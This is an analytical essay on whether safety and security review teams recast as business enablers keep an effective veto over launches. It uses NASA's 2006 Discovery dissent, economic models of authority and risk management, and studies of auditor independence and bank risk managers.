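# Do Safety Teams Recast as Business Enablers Keep the Power to Block Launches?

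## What it takes for a safety team to stop a launch

Most large organisations check a new product before putting it into use. Security staff look for ways an attacker could break in, compliance staff compare the plan with the law, and at companies that build AI, safety staff test what a new model can do and how someone might misuse it. For years, managers, consultants and professional bodies have urged these departments to become partners who help the business ship products, rather than the people who say no. It is less clear whether a department that takes this advice can still stop a launch. A launch here is any decision to put a product, model or feature into use, whether by the public or inside the company, and a reviewer is any person or department that checks the work beforehand for safety, security, legal or ethical risk.

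On 17 June 2006, NASA finished a two-day review of whether the space shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. Three years earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and punctured its wing, and Columbia broke up on re-entry. Engineers now worried about small foam ramps on Discovery's tank. They had rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning that over about 100 flights they expected foam from the ramps to cause catastrophic damage. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted "no-go", but Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, accepted the risk and kept the launch date.

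Both reviewers signed the flight certificate, but each crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote in his objection by hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Each also wrote that he would not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. Discovery flew on 4 July and returned safely, but that does not settle whether Griffin judged well, because a hazard rated over 100 flights will usually not cause harm on any one of them.

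The objection could hold only if O'Connor and Scolese knew about the foam, were willing to refuse, and could not be overruled. They knew about the foam, and they were willing to refuse in front of a crowded room while the agency was hurrying to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. But Griffin, who was above them, was free to overrule them. SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records him telling the press afterward that safety and engineering staff must tell managers exactly what they think, "but all of that is advice".

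The two no-go votes did not stop the launch, but they helped move the decision to a named person who had to defend it in public. O'Connor told reporters that he voted no-go partly to make sure the decision reached the highest level. The shuttle program manager, Wayne Hale, agreed that the risk was too great for a program manager to take on alone.

### Authority, veto and override

Formal authority is the written right to make or block a decision, which Griffin had and O'Connor lacked. Real authority is effective control over what the organisation decides, whatever the written rule says. Economists have developed formal models of this distinction. A security chief with no right to block anything may have a great deal of real authority if the chief executive has never overruled their advice. A risk committee that must sign every release form may have almost none if its members expect to lose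 their jobs for refusing. American prosecutors look beyond the written rule for the same reason. The Justice Department's guidance on corporate compliance, in the copy annotated by the software vendor NAVEX, includes the question of whether a company's programme is "adequately resourced and empowered".

An effective veto is a refusal that in practice stops a launch until someone resolves the reviewer's concern. An override is a more senior person's decision to launch despite the reviewer's refusal or warning. An override is not misconduct in itself, because somebody has to weigh one risk against others and the reviewer is not always right. The reasons Griffin gave were that shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps without losing a vehicle to them, and that damage on the way up would leave the crew time in orbit to choose between repair and rescue.

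An effective veto depends on three conditions:

- Detection: the reviewer learns of the danger while there is still time to act on it.
- Refusal: the reviewer is willing to say no.
- Holding: nobody overrides the refusal.

Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two are met. Detection fails when a product team never submits its project, or submits a description that leaves out the dangerous part. Refusal fails when the reviewer sees the danger and signs anyway, perhaps because a bonus depends on the ship date, or because the reviewer has come to see every refusal as a professional failure. The third condition, that the refusal holds, failed at NASA. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that AI companies state publicly who can stop a system, gives a similar list. It defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge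 the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while intervention can still alter the outcome. If nobody can reverse a launch, the intervention has to come before it.

Because a veto needs all three conditions, the probability that a reviewer stops a dangerous launch is a product:

P(stop) = P(detection) × P(refusal, given detection) × P(holding, given refusal)

A department can therefore improve on one factor and still end up weaker overall. The enabler role may well raise the first factor while lowering the second.

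### The enabler role

In the enabler role, a reviewer's job is to help the business launch safely, not to decide whether it may launch. The usual argument for this role starts from a complaint about the "department of no". Venture in Security's *Security is not the department of "No"* reports near-weekly calls for security to stop being that department and become a "business enabler", but objects that security is more often the department that gets told no. Olivier Busolini, who heads security at Mashreq Bank in the United Arab Emirates, however, describes the old image of the security chief who says no as "no longer acceptable" in Infosecurity Europe's *The CISO's New Mandate*.

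Security chiefs have largely accepted the role of business enabler. For *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (2025), Ruth, Rivera and colleagues interviewed 16 current and former chief information security officers in the United States in 2023. All 16 described their responsibility as enabling the organisation to meet its business goals. "My job isn't to make us the most secure," one said. Another compared security to seatbelts, describing their purpose as letting cars go faster. Sixteen people can't represent a profession, and the researchers found some of them through personal contacts, but the unanimity is striking.

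The idea is older than its use in security. Human resources departments adopted it in the late 1990s, when the management scholar Dave Ulrich urged them to become strategic partners to the business as well as administrators of its rules. Finance departments followed with "finance business partners", accountants who work alongside an operating division and help it plan. Their predecessors had mainly checked the division's spending.

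Risk management and internal audit made the same shift through the three lines model, which divides risk work within an organisation. The first line runs the business and owns its risks. The second line, which includes most risk, compliance and security departments, oversees and advises on those risks. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) traces the model to at least 2003, when Britain's financial regulator noted that many firms already used "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, published its own version in 2013. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) reports that most listed companies now use the model, which is especially popular in finance.

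In July 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) dropped "of defense" from the name of its Three Lines model. The IIA (2020) explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. In *What the new Three Lines Model means for internal audit*, the consultant Eddie Best read the change as recognition that risk and assurance work is a "genuine enabler" of strategic success, and he also welcomed the continuity with the old scheme. In the revised model, the IIA describes second-line roles as "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" and says an organisation may blend them with first-line roles or keep the two separate.

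The IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new statement on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. The second line's job description barely changed, since "support" and "challenge" were both already in the 2020 model. The risk commentator Norman Marks nonetheless welcomes the new wording as a shift from overseeing the business to supporting it, and in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* he would go further and treat risk management as decision support. In the passages Marks quotes from the 2013 version, the second line's task was to help build controls and monitor them, with no right to block anything. Dropping "defense" changed what the profession said its work was for, but it did not remove a veto, because the passages on the second line contained none.

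### The case for enabling

The best argument for the enabler role is that it brings reviewers in early. A reviewer who first sees a product in its final week can only approve it or hold it up, and either choice has serious drawbacks. A reviewer who sits in on the design can change it while changes are still easy. T.E.N.'s *The New CISO*, a summary of advice to security chiefs, recommends joining projects at the beginning so that security flaws do not delay the release. ISACA's *What smart business leaders do when cybersecurity blocks progress* makes the same point from the executives' side, calling it "a recipe for conflict" to bring the security chief in late. In the Discovery review, for example, engineers had tried a new ramp design in the wind tunnel and it had failed, so by June the choice was between flying with the old ramps and waiting. If a better design had been ready, O'Connor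 would have had no reason to refuse.

Acting as an enabler should also bring a safety team better information. According to *Cybersecurity vs everyone*, people find ways around a department they regard as a burden. Reviewers cannot assess a project that bypasses them. An engineer who expects help is also more likely to mention awkward details. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) builds this into its advice on workplace culture. The first principle in its *The cyber security culture iceberg diagram* is that security measures should "help rather than hinder", and the second is that people should feel able to report problems without fear.

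These gains are real, but they are mostly in detection and early repair, and the worry is about refusal. ramimac.me's *Saying no* grants that talks urging security to become a "Department of Yes" contain good lessons, but warns that they may imply that saying no is inherently bad. A reviewer who comes to believe this will find more dangers but block launches over fewer of them.

A safety department that becomes a business enabler may learn of more dangerous launches but refuse fewer of them. The actual rates would have to be measured, but invented figures show how this trade might come out. Suppose an old-style department learns of half the dangerous launches, refuses 80% of those, and sees 90% of its refusals hold. It stops 36% of dangerous launches. As an enabler it learns of 90%, and its refusals hold as often as before. If it now refuses 40% of the dangerous launches it learns of, it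 stops about 32% of the total, and if it refuses half, it stops about 41%. Its refusal rate could therefore fall from 80% to about 44% before it stopped fewer dangerous launches than the old department did. This calculation leaves out faults the business repaired before anyone had to refuse.

### Four changes that often arrive together

When a company announces that its security or safety department is now a business enabler, it may be changing any of four things.

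Recasting a safety team as a business enabler may change only its language. In *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, the NCSC's Kate R asks security professionals whether they consider security a business enabler and, if so, how their "language and behaviour" reflect it. A department can answer yes, write friendlier emails and offer an alternative with every refusal while keeping all its existing powers.

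The company may also change the reporting line. Ruth and colleagues note that some security chiefs report to the chief executive and others to the head of technology, the head of operations, the chief risk officer or the general counsel. A security chief under the head of technology works for the person whose projects most need checking. Embedding goes further by placing reviewers inside the teams whose work they check, or under the same manager. The three lines model permits a wide range of reporting lines, including from the head of a second-line department directly to the board, as the law requires at some financial institutions. But the IIA holds that such roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting line.

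Targets and pay also affect whether a safety team can stop a launch. IANS's *Transform Security From a Blocker to a Business Enabler*, a guide from an advisory firm, pairs the move away from a "gatekeeper" model with service catalogues, service-level agreements and shared accountability. A service-level agreement typically commits a department to answer within a set time. That is reasonable for routine requests, but it rewards speed, and the slow cases are often the ones that need a refusal. For a veto, independence means that the reviewer's pay, promotion, budget and reporting line do not depend on the people whose work is under review. A company can end that independence by tying the reviewer's bonus to the product team's delivery dates, even if the organisation chart stays the same.

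The last requirement is decision rights, meaning who may approve, block or accept a risk. A company that turns its reviewers from approvers into advisers removes their formal authority. Advice to become an enabler often ends up recommending this. ITWeb reports that the Gartner analyst Tom Scholtz urged security leaders to stop trying to be the enterprise's protector and become its enabler, and the article goes on to recommend "letting go of the need for full control". Taken literally, that second recommendation would change who decides, not just how security leaders see their job. Many security chiefs have little control to give up. One told Ruth and colleagues that "all we can do is highlight" issues.

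The change of language and the other three changes can happen separately, so a department may go through those three while everyone still calls it the department of no. A report that some team "became an enabler and lost its teeth" therefore proves little unless we know what else the company changed at the time. The new language, a new boss or a new bonus scheme could each have been what weakened the team.

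### Why counting blocked launches misleads

The number of launches a safety team has blocked is an unreliable measure of whether it has kept its power, because a count of zero can have several causes. Suppose a team reviews 100 launches in a year and blocks none. Its staff may have joined every project early and repaired each serious fault before the final meeting. They may have seen serious faults and signed anyway. Or the dangerous projects may never have reached them, because the people behind those projects expected trouble and did not submit them. The team is working well only in the first case.

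A high count of blocked launches is no easier to interpret than a low one. The safety team may be strong, it may hear about everything too late, or it may block trivial things to show its worth. If a company set a target for blocked launches, the team would soon block enough to meet it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a count of stops "is not a score" and prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. This measure captures the ordinary work of a good reviewer, who more often gets a feature removed or a release narrowed than a launch cancelled. But a product team can make a cosmetic change and say the objection is resolved. The record should therefore state what the reviewer objected to, what the team changed, and whether the reviewer then withdrew the objection.

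Recorded overrides are the other valuable sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to name whoever overrode a warning, and to be made before anyone acts on the decision. A recorded override shows that a reviewer detected a danger and was willing to refuse. A record with no overrides is as ambiguous as a count of zero stops, but a company can narrow the possibilities by comparing the products that launched with those that were reviewed. Any product that launched without review escaped detection altogether.

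The Discovery review did not block the launch, so a count of blocked launches would be the same if O'Connor and Scolese had kept quiet. But the certificate with the crossed-out sentence records who objected and why, and Griffin's acceptance of the risk is on record beside it.

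## Models of advice, refusal and override

Michael Griffin could overrule two senior reviewers on Discovery because he had formal authority. Bosses with that authority often follow their subordinates' advice anyway. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that they do so because the person with the right to decide often knows less than the person giving the advice.

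### A written veto without information

The model has two parties, a principal and an agent, such as a chief executive and a division manager. They can carry out one project or none. At first, all the projects look alike to both, and at least one would be very bad for each party. If they carry out none, both get a payoff of zero.

Each party chooses how much effort to put into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability e. More effort raises these probabilities, at an increasing cost. The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth b to the agent. Their interests overlap only partly, so the agent's favourite brings the principal αB on average, and the principal's favourite brings the agent βb. Both α and β lie between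 0 and 1, and a higher figure means closer interests, or "congruence". When the principal has formal authority, the expected payoffs are:

Principal: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − cost of effort

Agent: E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b − cost of effort

The middle term in each line covers the case where the agent has learned about the projects and the principal has not. The principal may refuse the agent's proposal, but would then get zero instead of an average of αB. Picking a different project blindly could be disastrous. The principal therefore approves whatever the agent proposes, which gives the agent real authority without formal authority.

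If a reviewer with a written veto is the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model and a product team is the agent, the reviewer signs whenever they have failed to learn what the product does. The veto changes the outcome only when the reviewer has found something out, so a company that grants a veto without the time or access to investigate has granted very little power. Workload matters for the same reason, because Aghion and Tirole show that a principal who supervises more agents investigates each one less.

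This result assumes that an unexamined proposal is, on average, better for the veto holder than no project. A reviewer who expects an unexamined launch to do more harm than good would refuse it unread. A footnote in the paper also describes how an uninformed principal can use a veto. If one of the plausible projects would harm the principal, and the agent has hard information, meaning evidence the principal can check without effort, the principal can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. A reviewer could likewise demand test results before signing, but assurances would not be enough, because the reviewer cannot verify them.

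### Advice that the boss always follows

The same model covers a reviewer with no right to block anything. The chief executive is the principal and the reviewer is the agent. If the chief executive trusts the reviewer and is too busy to investigate, he or she adopts the reviewer's recommendation. Such a reviewer can have more real authority than a committee that signs forms it does not understand.

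But this authority is least dependable when the launch is contested. Once informed, a principal picks the project they prefer, whatever the agent recommends. Griffin had heard the engineers' case about the foam and reached a different view, so he no longer had to defer to them. The model also has only one agent, whereas a chief executive deciding on a launch hears from the product team as well. A busy executive who trusts the head of product more than the head of safety will take the head of product's advice.

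Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, go further and assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority then exists only at the top, and a reviewer's veto is the boss's promise not to overrule, which the boss has reasons to keep. Aghion and Tirole sketch one such reason. A patient boss who will deal with many subordinates can gain from a reputation for intervening only in important matters, because subordinates who expect to get their way work harder to become informed. In a single encounter, the boss would overrule them whenever doing so benefited the boss. This kind of promise is weakest when one launch is worth more to the boss than the reputation.

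Overrides can also make problems less likely to be found. In the model, an agent who expects the principal to take over the decision puts less effort into learning about the projects. If a safety team's findings rarely change anything, its staff have less reason to look for problems.

### What the product team tells the reviewer

Aghion and Tirole's model also shows when people tell a helpful reviewer more. Suppose the agent knows something that would make the principal's investigation easier. Sharing it makes the principal more likely to become informed, in which case the agent gets βb. Keeping quiet preserves the agent's chance e of getting b, so the agent shares the information only if β is greater than e. In the model, a product team withholds such information if it understands its product well and expects the reviewer's preferred version to hurt it.

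An agent with formal authority can share information without fearing that the principal will use it to overrule them. A reviewer who gives up the veto may therefore hear more from the product team. But when the two sides' interests are close enough and sharing information takes some effort, the agent may share more if the principal keeps authority. So a reviewer can also learn more by earning the product team's trust while keeping the veto.

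The enabler role plausibly raises both measures of congruence, which have opposite effects on detection. A team that expects useful help has a higher β and volunteers more information. A reviewer who shares the team's goals has a higher α, which in the model makes the principal investigate less. The net effect depends on how much of what the reviewer needs to know would come from the team and how much from independent checking.

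Timing affects detection too. In a version of the model where the principal investigates only after receiving a proposal, delay reduces profit, so the principal checks less when the product has a short commercial life. If α is high enough, the principal approves without checking. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent with an unwelcome project might submit it late to cut the time for checking. But the principal might recognise a late submission as a warning sign and check more carefully.

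Some companies let a team launch a product without approval but allow the reviewer to shut it down later. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement "contingent delegation". The principal reverses a project only when the expected loss from leaving it alone is larger than the cost of reversing it. The reviewer therefore keeps power over the worst cases but loses it over those where the harm is smaller than the cost of withdrawal.

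### When an independent risk manager fails

A difference of interests can be useful, though Aghion and Tirole treat it mainly as a problem. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar modelled a firm in which one person chooses a project and another carries it out. If the second person has different preferences, the first has more reason to choose on the evidence, but people work less hard on projects they dislike.

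After the credit crisis, the same three economists, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, applied this idea to banks in *Financial Risk Management* (2009). In their model, a trader chooses one of two assets and a risk manager approves or refuses the purchase. Each asset pays off in one of two equally likely situations and loses money in the other. Their average returns are equal, but asset 1 has larger gains and larger losses. The trader prefers asset 1 because traders share in the gains and bear none of the losses. Before the trader chooses, both see a signal that identifies the true situation with probability p, which is above one half. The risk manager then learns the cost of tying up the bank's capital, and approves the purchase only if their own expected reward exceeds that cost.

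When the signal favours asset 2, the trader follows it if:

p × F(p × h₂) × g₂ > (1 − p) × F((1 − p) × h₁) × g₁

Here g₁ and g₂ are the trader's rewards if asset 1 or asset 2 succeeds, and h₁ and h₂ are the risk manager's. F(x) is the probability that capital costs less than x, and so the chance of approval. The left side is the trader's expected reward from the asset the signal favours, and the right side is the expected reward from gambling on asset 1.

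As an invented example, suppose the cost of capital is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the risk manager earns the same from either asset. If the signal is right 70% of the time, the trader follows it unless success with the risky asset pays more than about 5.4 times as much as success with the other. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, that limit falls to 2.25. Weaker evidence of danger therefore reduces the reviewer's influence even when the reviewer is just as independent. With a signal that is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 2.7 if the risk manager earns twice as much from the risky asset.

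The risk manager in this model influences the trader before refusing anything. The trader drops the bad purchase because approval is unlikely. A product team might likewise abandon a dangerous feature because it expects the safety team to refuse.

Landier and colleagues find that this influence weakens when either the trader's or the risk manager's pay rises more steeply with large gains, or when the risky asset becomes riskier. Flat pay for the risk manager helps, but a large enough reward for the trader can outweigh it. As a remedy, they consider charging more for capital when the evidence is against a purchase. In their model, a large enough charge always makes the trader follow the evidence, but in practice this remedy depends on good information and on market prices that reflect the risk.

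They also allow the trader to reward the risk manager for approval, for example with the prospect of a lucrative job on the trading side. Under further assumptions about costs and pay, such offers can win over a risk manager who would otherwise have restrained the trader. The danger grows with the gap between what the trader and the risk manager would earn from the risky asset, so flat pay for reviewers increases it by widening that gap. A safety reviewer whose best career move is into the product team may be less independent than the bonus scheme suggests.

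The model assumes that everyone sees the warning signal and that nobody can override the risk manager. These are two of the three conditions for an effective veto, so the model's results are about the third, the risk manager's willingness to refuse.

### A race that removes the checks

In *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019), by contrast, a firm may choose to skip its own risk checks even though everyone inside it wants to maximise its value. Many firms search for the same trading opportunity, which disappears once enough of them have used it. Each firm must decide in advance whether to run a risk check on any trade it finds. The check always identifies a trade that is bad for that particular firm, but it takes time, so a firm that runs it can arrive too late. A firm that skips it will make some trades that are bad for it.

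Let π be the average value of an unchecked trade, ρ the probability that the trade suits the firm, and V the value of a trade that does. If the opportunity lasts until time T, the two strategies are worth:

Without a check: P(finding it before T) × π

With a check: P(finding it early enough to finish the check before T) × ρ × V

The firm should check only if it expects the opportunity to last longer than some threshold. But each firm that skips the check leaves the others less time, both because it trades sooner and because it makes trades that a check would have blocked. Bouvard and Lee call the outcome a "race to the bottom".

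Suppose, again with invented figures, that firms take a week on average to find an opportunity and another week to check it. Nine trades in ten suit the firm and earn 2, and the tenth loses 8, so an unchecked trade earns 1 on average. The opportunity closes once 60% of the firms have traded. A firm should then check if it expects the opportunity to last more than about 1.6 weeks. If every firm checks, it lasts about 2.1 weeks, so each is right to check, and each earns 1.2 on average. If no firm checks, it lasts about 0.9 weeks, and each earns 0.6. All of them would earn more if they all checked, but no firm gains by starting alone, because the opportunity would close before it finished its one-week check.

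Bouvard and Lee work out which outcome should occur by giving each firm slightly different private information. Firms are more likely to drop their checks when unchecked trades look more profitable, competition is stronger, or searching speeds up relative to checking. They are more likely to keep checking when the possible losses are larger, but time pressure weakens this effect. In the extreme case, firms check in bad markets and stop in good ones, however useful the check would have been. A similar race could arise among AI companies if being first to release mattered enough.

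This race can defeat a safety team even when the team has no conflict with its managers. A chief executive who cares about losses may still remove a slow check because rivals have removed theirs. Bouvard and Lee therefore favour mandatory standards for the quality of risk management and see a possible case for subsidising faster checks. Capital requirements would change how much a firm stands to lose but would not end the race.

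The conclusion that everyone should check assumes that bad trades destroy value and that speed does not benefit society. If customers gain from faster service, less checking may be worthwhile. If a failed firm's business passes to its rivals, a firm may have more reason to check when others do not, since it would survive to take over their business. The model also assumes that a firm with a check always obeys it, so the model does not cover overrides.

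### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to compare three ways of organising a safety team. For each, it multiplies the rates at which the team detects dangers, refuses launches over them, and has its refusals hold. A separate gate reviews finished products and hears about few of the dangers, but it usually refuses when it finds one. An embedded enabler works inside the product team and hears about most dangers, but it refuses less often and its managers override it more often. The third arrangement also embeds the reviewers but protects their right to refuse.

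The company proposes 1,000 products, 100 dangerous and 900 sound. The embedded teams get 30 of the dangerous products repaired during design, while the separate gate reviews products too late for any to be repaired. Launching a dangerous product causes a loss of 10 units, and wrongly stopping a sound one causes a loss of 1.

| | Separate gate | Embedded enabler | Embedded team with protected refusal |
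|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Refusal, given detection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Holding, given refusal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of stopping a dangerous launch | 0.288 | 0.20 | 0.512 |
| Dangerous products repaired early | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Dangerous products launched | 71.2 | 56 | 34.2 |
| Sound products wrongly stopped | 90 | 18 | 45 |
| Total cost | 802 | 578 | 387 |

The embedded enabler detects twice as many dangers as the gate but is less likely to stop a dangerous launch. Better detection alone would not be enough to match the gate, because even a team that detected every danger would stop only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of them, compared with the gate's 28.8%. With detection at 0.8, the chance of refusing multiplied by the chance that the refusal holds must reach 0.288 ÷ 0.8 = 0.36 to match the gate. The company could achieve this by raising both chances to 0.6, or by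 raising either one to 0.72 and leaving the other at 0.5.

The enabler stops a smaller share of the dangerous products that reach a decision, but early repair means fewer of them get that far. If it repairs more than 11% of dangerous products early, it launches fewer of them than the gate does. A company could therefore become safer overall while its safety team lost some of its power to stop a launch. This is less reassuring if the team repairs the faults that are cheap to fix and leaves the expensive ones, because managers will resist a refusal most when the repair is expensive. For the remaining products, the chances that the team refuses a launch and that its refusal holds might then be well below 0.5.

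The harm from wrong refusals matters too. Without any early repair, the enabler would launch 80 dangerous products and the gate about 71, but the enabler would wrongly stop 72 fewer sound ones. The gate would then be the better choice only if launching a dangerous product did more than about eight times as much harm as wrongly stopping a sound one. A minor software fault might not do that much harm, but a product that could kill people could do far more.

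None of the models shows how large detection, refusal or holding actually is at any company. They suggest that the three affect one another, since frequent refusals may lead product teams to say less, and frequent overrides may lead reviewers to look less carefully. A company that changed one row of the table therefore could not assume the others would stay the same. Measured effects of independence can narrow the range, but Aghion and Tirole point out that a count of overrides misses the projects a subordinate never proposes because the answer would be no. The count may also miss objections that reviewers don't raise because they expect to lose.

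## Experiments and statistics on independent reviewers

The worked example used guesses for how often reviewers refuse the dangerous launches they detect: 50% for an embedded reviewer and 80% for a protected one. Researchers have measured similar behavior in factories, accounting firms and banks. The most reliable evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned which reviewers were independent. Without random assignment, companies with independent reviewers may do better simply because careful companies choose such reviewers.

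### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

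The researchers randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system in 2009 and kept them in it for two years. They also chose each factory's auditor at random, instead of letting the factory choose. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other factories reported paying 24,000 on average, which was too little to cover taking and testing the samples. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year the fund tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

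Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat readings put 59% of them over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings.

Auditors cannot close a factory, so reporting a violation is the closest they come to a refusal. Across all pollutants, repeat readings under the old system found about 44% of samples over the limit, while auditors reported about 16%, or roughly 35% of the violations. Under the new system, repeat readings found violations in 39% of samples and auditors reported them in 33%, or about 86% of the violations. These shares are approximate because wrongly reported violations can offset missed ones in the totals.

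In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same firm, those under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show that a factory met the limit. The new system therefore did not work just by attracting more honest people.

A conflict of interest can make reviewers less likely to find problems, as well as less likely to refuse approval. Duflo and colleagues infer from the low fees that auditors under the old system often did not take all the samples. An auditor who has already agreed to report a pass has no reason to pay for a test. A safety team that expects to approve a product may likewise skip the test that would make approval awkward.

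Honest reports also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, although a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so the others had less reason to clean up. It did use those penalties, cutting off water or electricity to about one factory in ten in the year before the trial. Better reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had been unwilling to act.

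Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which part of the new system mattered most, because they introduced most of it as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory that still chose its own auditor could pick a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee. Choosing the auditor at random would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every factory in the new system.

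For a company's own safety team, the Gujarat trial is strong evidence that reviewers report more dangers when the people under review do not choose or pay them. It is weaker evidence for changing the reporting line alone, because the auditors also received a higher fee and knew that someone might repeat their work.

### Taking a side without noticing

Many of the old-system auditors in Gujarat must have known their figures were false. A reviewer inside a company might instead approve too much, and still pass an honesty test, because they had come to believe sincerely that the products were safe. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

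Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this bias in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms judged five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Nine later withdrew their responses. Half the auditors were told to imagine that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other group.

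Eight percentage points is a large effect for one line of instructions, given that these auditors had good reason to be strict. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Nobody asked them to justify their answers or meet the client. But the result would be fairly easy to get by chance (p = 0.037), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how favourably they valued the company's accounts.

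The other two experiments tested whether people could set a role aside when they had a reason to. Each used 112 volunteers in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an adviser for each. After advising their client, each adviser privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million figure from a panel of finance and accounting professors.

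In the second experiment, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. In the third experiment the gap was smaller, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The advisers knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's. In the third, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the panel, but only 25% were.

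Moore and colleagues expected money and friendship to make the bias worse. In the second experiment, some advisers earned a flat fee, some earned a share of the client's gain, and some hoped for future business from the client. In the third, some advisers spent a few minutes getting to know their client and others never met theirs. Neither change had a significant effect on the private estimates. If that result holds, a flat salary will not keep safety reviewers neutral once they have taken the product team's side. But each experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

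This study and the Gujarat trial, where money mattered a great deal, measured different things, so their results may not conflict. Someone else can check a pollution reading, and a better-paid auditor with a reason to be accurate can write down the true number. The value of a company is a matter of judgement, so an adviser who wants to be accurate may not know whether to raise or lower an estimate. Reviews of new products involve both measurement and judgement, and paying reviewers independently may do more to make test results accurate than to improve decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

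Only 17% of the advisers who hoped for future business endorsed the client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the other advisers. Two-thirds of the changes they suggested moved the valuation further in the client's favor. A safety reviewer who sends back many proposals may likewise look good in the team's records while helping the product team get more of what it wants.

An adviser in these experiments represented one side of a sale, while an enabler is supposed to help the business and keep the product safe. The duty to keep the product safe might reduce the bias. But a reviewer in a company works with the same colleagues for years, while participants in the experiments had known each other for at most a few minutes before work began.

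### Adding a reviewer who can refuse

Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Unlike the Gujarat auditors and the advisers, the bank's risk managers could stop a loan themselves. The bank paid its loan officers more when they lent more, but paid its risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible if too many loans went bad. The risk managers worked in a single city and never met the customers.

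A computer rated each application, with higher numbers meaning more risk, and compared the loan amount with the home's value. Loan officers could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones needed approval from a risk manager, whose decision was final. Until the end of April 2009, only loans for more than the home's full value needed a risk manager's approval. The bank then extended the rule to some smaller loans with poor ratings, which let Berg compare the periods before and after the change.

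The change was clearest among loans worth 90% to 100% of the home's value. The table shows the share of these loans that defaulted within two years, from figures Berg presented in Chicago in May 2014.

| Rating | Applications up to April 2009 | Applications from May 2009 | Needed a risk manager from May 2009 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 3–4 | 5.26% | 3.42% | No |
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | No |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Yes |
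| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Yes |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Yes |

Before the change, loans rated 6 defaulted more often than loans rated 5, as expected. Afterwards, they defaulted less often than loans rated 5, even though the computer still rated them as riskier. Defaults fell in every row, partly because the economy improved, but they fell by about half for loans rated 5 and by about four-fifths for loans rated 6 or 7.

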